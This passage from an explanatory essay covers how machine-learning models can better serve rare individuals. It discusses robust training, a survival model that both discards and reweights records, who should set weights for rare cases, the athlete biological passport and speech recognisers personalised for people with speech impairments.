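Results on hospital records are less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried balancing, separate models for each group and several kinds of DRO on five prediction tasks. With few exceptions, none of these methods beat ordinary training on all the data. The photographs contained a known shortcut and enough information for a model to work without it. Groups defined by age, sex or race may differ more in how predictable their outcomes are, which no weighting can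 change. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better data may be necessary. Their groups were also large, so the study provides little evidence about the extreme tail.

Group-based training can work on large language models too. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that its version gave a 70-billion-parameter model lower loss than ordinary fine-tuning did in all nine groups examined.

### A rare person or a bad record

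Group DRO requires labels showing who belongs to which group. Without them, a training method can put extra weight on the records that the model fits worst. This can pick out badly served people whom nobody has thought to define as a group, but it also picks out errors in the data.

Suppose 1,000 records include ten from patients with a rare disease and 20 with a wrongly recorded outcome. The loss is about 1 on ordinary records, 6 on the rare patients and 9 on the errors. A method that concentrates on the 2% of records with the highest loss will train only on errors. Discarding that 2% first solves this, because the rare patients then have the highest loss among the remaining records. But if the loss is 9 on the rare patients and 6 on the errors, the same rule discards all ten rare patients and ten of the errors, then concentrates on the other ten errors.

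A method published in October 2026 combines discarding and concentrating. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, designed it for survival models, which predict how long patients will live. In its simplest form, the goal is

min over θ { min over q′ { max over q { Σ q_i ℓ_i } } }, where 0 ≤ q′_i ≤ 1/((1 − ε)n) and 0 ≤ q_i ≤ q′_i/α

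Here ℓ_i is the loss on record i, n is the number of records, and the weights q and q′ each add up to 1. The minimum over q′ drops the share ε of records with the highest loss, and the maximum over q puts all the weight on the worst-fitted share α of the rest. With 1,000 records, ε at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the method drops 50 records and trains on the 95 worst-fitted of the other 950. Standard survival models compare patients with one another, so their total loss isn't a sum of separate losses for each record. For these models, the algorithm adjusts both sets of weights gradually.

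The researchers used data on 1,793 people with breast cancer and 7,874 people aged 50 or over from a Minnesota county. They divided the first set into four groups by age and tumour type and the second into four by age and sex, but hid the groups during training. They then added errors to 2% of the training records for simple linear models and 5% for neural networks. The table shows the C-index for the worst-served group, which is the chance that a model correctly predicts which of two people will die first. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

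| Data and model | Standard | Guards against errors only | Focuses on the worst-fitted only | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, linear | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| Minnesota, linear | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| Minnesota, neural network | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.624 | 0.630 |

The combined method clearly helped on the breast cancer data. On the Minnesota data, its lead was smaller than the usual variation between runs (about 0.035), and its survival probabilities were less accurate than the standard model's. With no added errors, the standard neural network did slightly better in the worst-served group on both datasets. The smallest group was 7% of its dataset, so none of the groups are tail subgroups.

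Kim and colleagues made the errors by taking the patients whom a standard model rated most likely to die and giving them new survival times, as if their risk were low. In a real hospital, a record of a very ill patient living for years could be a mistake, or it could describe one of the exceptional responders Azhir and colleagues want doctors to learn from, and the method would tend to set both aside.

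A hospital could have someone check the records this step picks out instead of discarding them. Checking fifty charts in a thousand is manageable, and a doctor who treated the patient may know whether the entry is right.

### Who should decide the weights

How much weight to give rare cases is partly a technical question. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added about 1,000 hours of impaired speech to the roughly 100,000 hours used to train a Google speech recogniser, and varied the weight given to the impaired speech in training.

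| Weight on impaired speech | Word error rate, mild impairment | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% |

A weight of 0.1 was best for everyone and did not affect ordinary speech. At a weight of 10, people with mild impairments did worse than if the developers had added nothing. Up to a point, then, developers can serve rare users better without serving common users worse, and they can find that point by testing.

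Azhir and colleagues propose minimising the loss on common cases plus the loss on rare ones multiplied by a weight, λ, while keeping performance on common cases above a set floor. They regard the choice of λ as political. Clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists would choose it together, much as committees write clinical guidelines, then record their reasons and revisit the decision. A centre for rare heart diseases might reasonably choose a higher λ than a community hospital, but anyone who wanted λ close to zero would have to justify neglecting rare cases.

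The floor is essential because the extra weight given to rare patients adds up. If 5% of patients have some rare disease and each counts ten times, they account for about a third of the training objective. Group DRO avoids the need to negotiate these weights, but only by always giving priority to the worst-served group, however small it is and however little its errors matter.

Weighting also distorts a model's probabilities. If a patient has a 1% chance of a deadly heart inflammation and training counts such cases ten times, the model will estimate the chance at about 9%. Where a model can already recognise the rare cases, it is better to keep its probabilities accurate and lower the threshold for ordering a test. The value judgement is then in the threshold, where the doctor and patient can see it and disagree with it.

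### The athlete biological passport

All these methods use data from other people to model a rare person. The athlete biological passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency adopted in 2009, uses the athlete's own past results. It tracks blood markers such as haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein that transfusions and some drugs increase. A single limit for everyone would flag athletes with naturally high haemoglobin and miss doping in those with naturally low levels.

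The calculation is the same as for pooling a small group's result with the overall one. The personal estimate starts at the population mean and moves towards the athlete's own average as readings accumulate. The weight on that average is w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n), but here τ is the spread between people, σ is the spread of one person's readings and n is the number of readings so far. The next reading should fall around the personal estimate with a variance of σ² + wσ²/n. The first term is the person's normal fluctuation, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about their true level.

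Suppose the population mean is 15 grams per decilitre, the spread between people is 1 and the spread within a person is 0.5. One athlete's readings average 17.5.

| Earlier readings | Personal estimate | 99% range for the next reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 12.1–17.9 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 15.3–18.7 |
| 4 | 17.35 | 15.9–18.8 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 16.2–18.8 |

After four readings, a result of 18.2 counts as normal for this athlete, although it is outside the population range. A result of 15.5 is close to the population mean but suspicious for this athlete. Most of the improvement comes from the first reading.

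An unusual result can have causes other than doping, so experts review the whole profile and consider illness, blood loss and training at altitude. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An athlete who never dopes has about an 18% chance of at least one result outside a 99% range in 20 tests.

The same method would help the muscular man with high creatinine, even if nobody had recorded his muscle mass.

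### Where personal baselines fail

At first contact, a model has no history of the person, so it uses the population's range and serves a rare person as badly as it would without personal baselines. Some decisions happen only once, and an employer who screens an applicant or a doctor who meets an unconscious patient may have no earlier data to use.

A personal baseline that updates with each reading can miss a slow change. If the athlete's haemoglobin falls by 0.1 between readings, it drops from 17.5 to 15.5 over 20 intervals. By then the personal range is about 15.2 to 17.9, so a reading of 15.5 raises no alarm, though it would have after four steady readings. Keeping the earliest readings as a fixed reference, or testing for a trend, would catch the decline.

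A personal baseline also shows what is usual for someone, which may not be healthy. An athlete with an inherited heart disease could have the same abnormal ECG every year.

Finally, the calculation's figure for normal fluctuation comes from other people. If this athlete's readings vary by 1 instead of 0.5, about one in five new readings will fall outside the supposed 99% range calculated after four readings. Someone with an unusual body may also have unusual fluctuations. A long personal record also makes a rare person easier to re-identify.

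### Speech recognisers fitted to one speaker

Developers can also retrain a model on a person's own data. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, Tobin and Tomanek (2021) trained a separate speech recogniser for each of 195 people, most of whom had a speech impairment. The table shows how many reached a word error rate of 15% on commands such as "Turn on the radio". At that rate, Google's assistant carries out about 80% of commands.

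| Impairment | No recordings | 50 phrases (3–4 minutes) | 250 phrases (about 18 minutes) | All recordings (typically 2 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Moderate | 10% | 60% | 81% | 94% |
| Severe | 10% | 27% | 47% | 69% |

A few minutes of speech is enough for most people with mild impairments. People with severe impairments need far more, and recording is often hardest for them. Everyone in the study had recorded over 1,000 phrases, so it left out people who could not record that many.

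Adapting a model to one speaker can greatly reduce its errors. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026) adapted Whisper to a German speaker whose speech had become very hard to understand because of a brain disease. Whisper's initial error rate on the speaker's read sentences was 128.4%, which is possible because added words count as errors. It fell to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings and to 9.7% with nearly 100 hours. On everyday speech, 1.4 hours of recordings reduced the error rate only to 38.0%, so tests on read sentences can overstate how well a system works in daily use.

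Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, retrained Whisper on his own speech using consumer hardware. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* reports that the error rate on 100 new phrases fell from 30% to 12%. He then built a phone app that repeats what he says in a synthetic voice.

Personal models still make fewer errors than general ones trained on impaired speech. When Tobin and colleagues compared training data for one type of model, the error rate was 38.2% with no impaired speech, 26.4% with other people's impaired speech, and 11.3% with the speaker's own. A larger general model reached 17.5% without requiring the user to record anything.

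Other people's recordings can also improve recognition of an individual's speech. *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database* (Xiao, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found that training on several Mandarin speakers with dysarthria together gave error rates up to 13.15% lower than training on the target speaker alone. It is sensible to train a model on many impaired speakers first and then adapt it to one.

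Old data about a person can also stop being useful. In *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025), adding recordings from before the speaker's illness did not generally help, so someone with a progressive disease may have to keep making new recordings.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on which of the four causes of error is at work.

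| Cause | More weight on rare cases | Personal baseline or model |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar people in the data | Helps if there are enough examples to learn a pattern; does nothing if there are none | Helps, because it needs the person's own data instead |
| A signal that means something different in this person | Helps if the data also contain a feature that tells the cases apart | Helps if the signal is stable for this person |
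| A missing fact | Mostly moves errors onto other people | Helps if the fact has a steady effect on the person's readings |
| Altered or deleted records | Cannot restore them, and automatic discarding may remove more | Helps with new readings, unless software rejects those as errors too |

For a patient with a very rare disease, extra weight in training and a personal baseline may not be enough, but specialised tools that look up medical knowledge can supply what the training data lack. The woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards is harder to help. Extra weight does not help if the training footage shows nobody who moves as she does, and a car that encounters her only once has no record of how she usually travels. Developers would have to add real or simulated footage of people who move that way.
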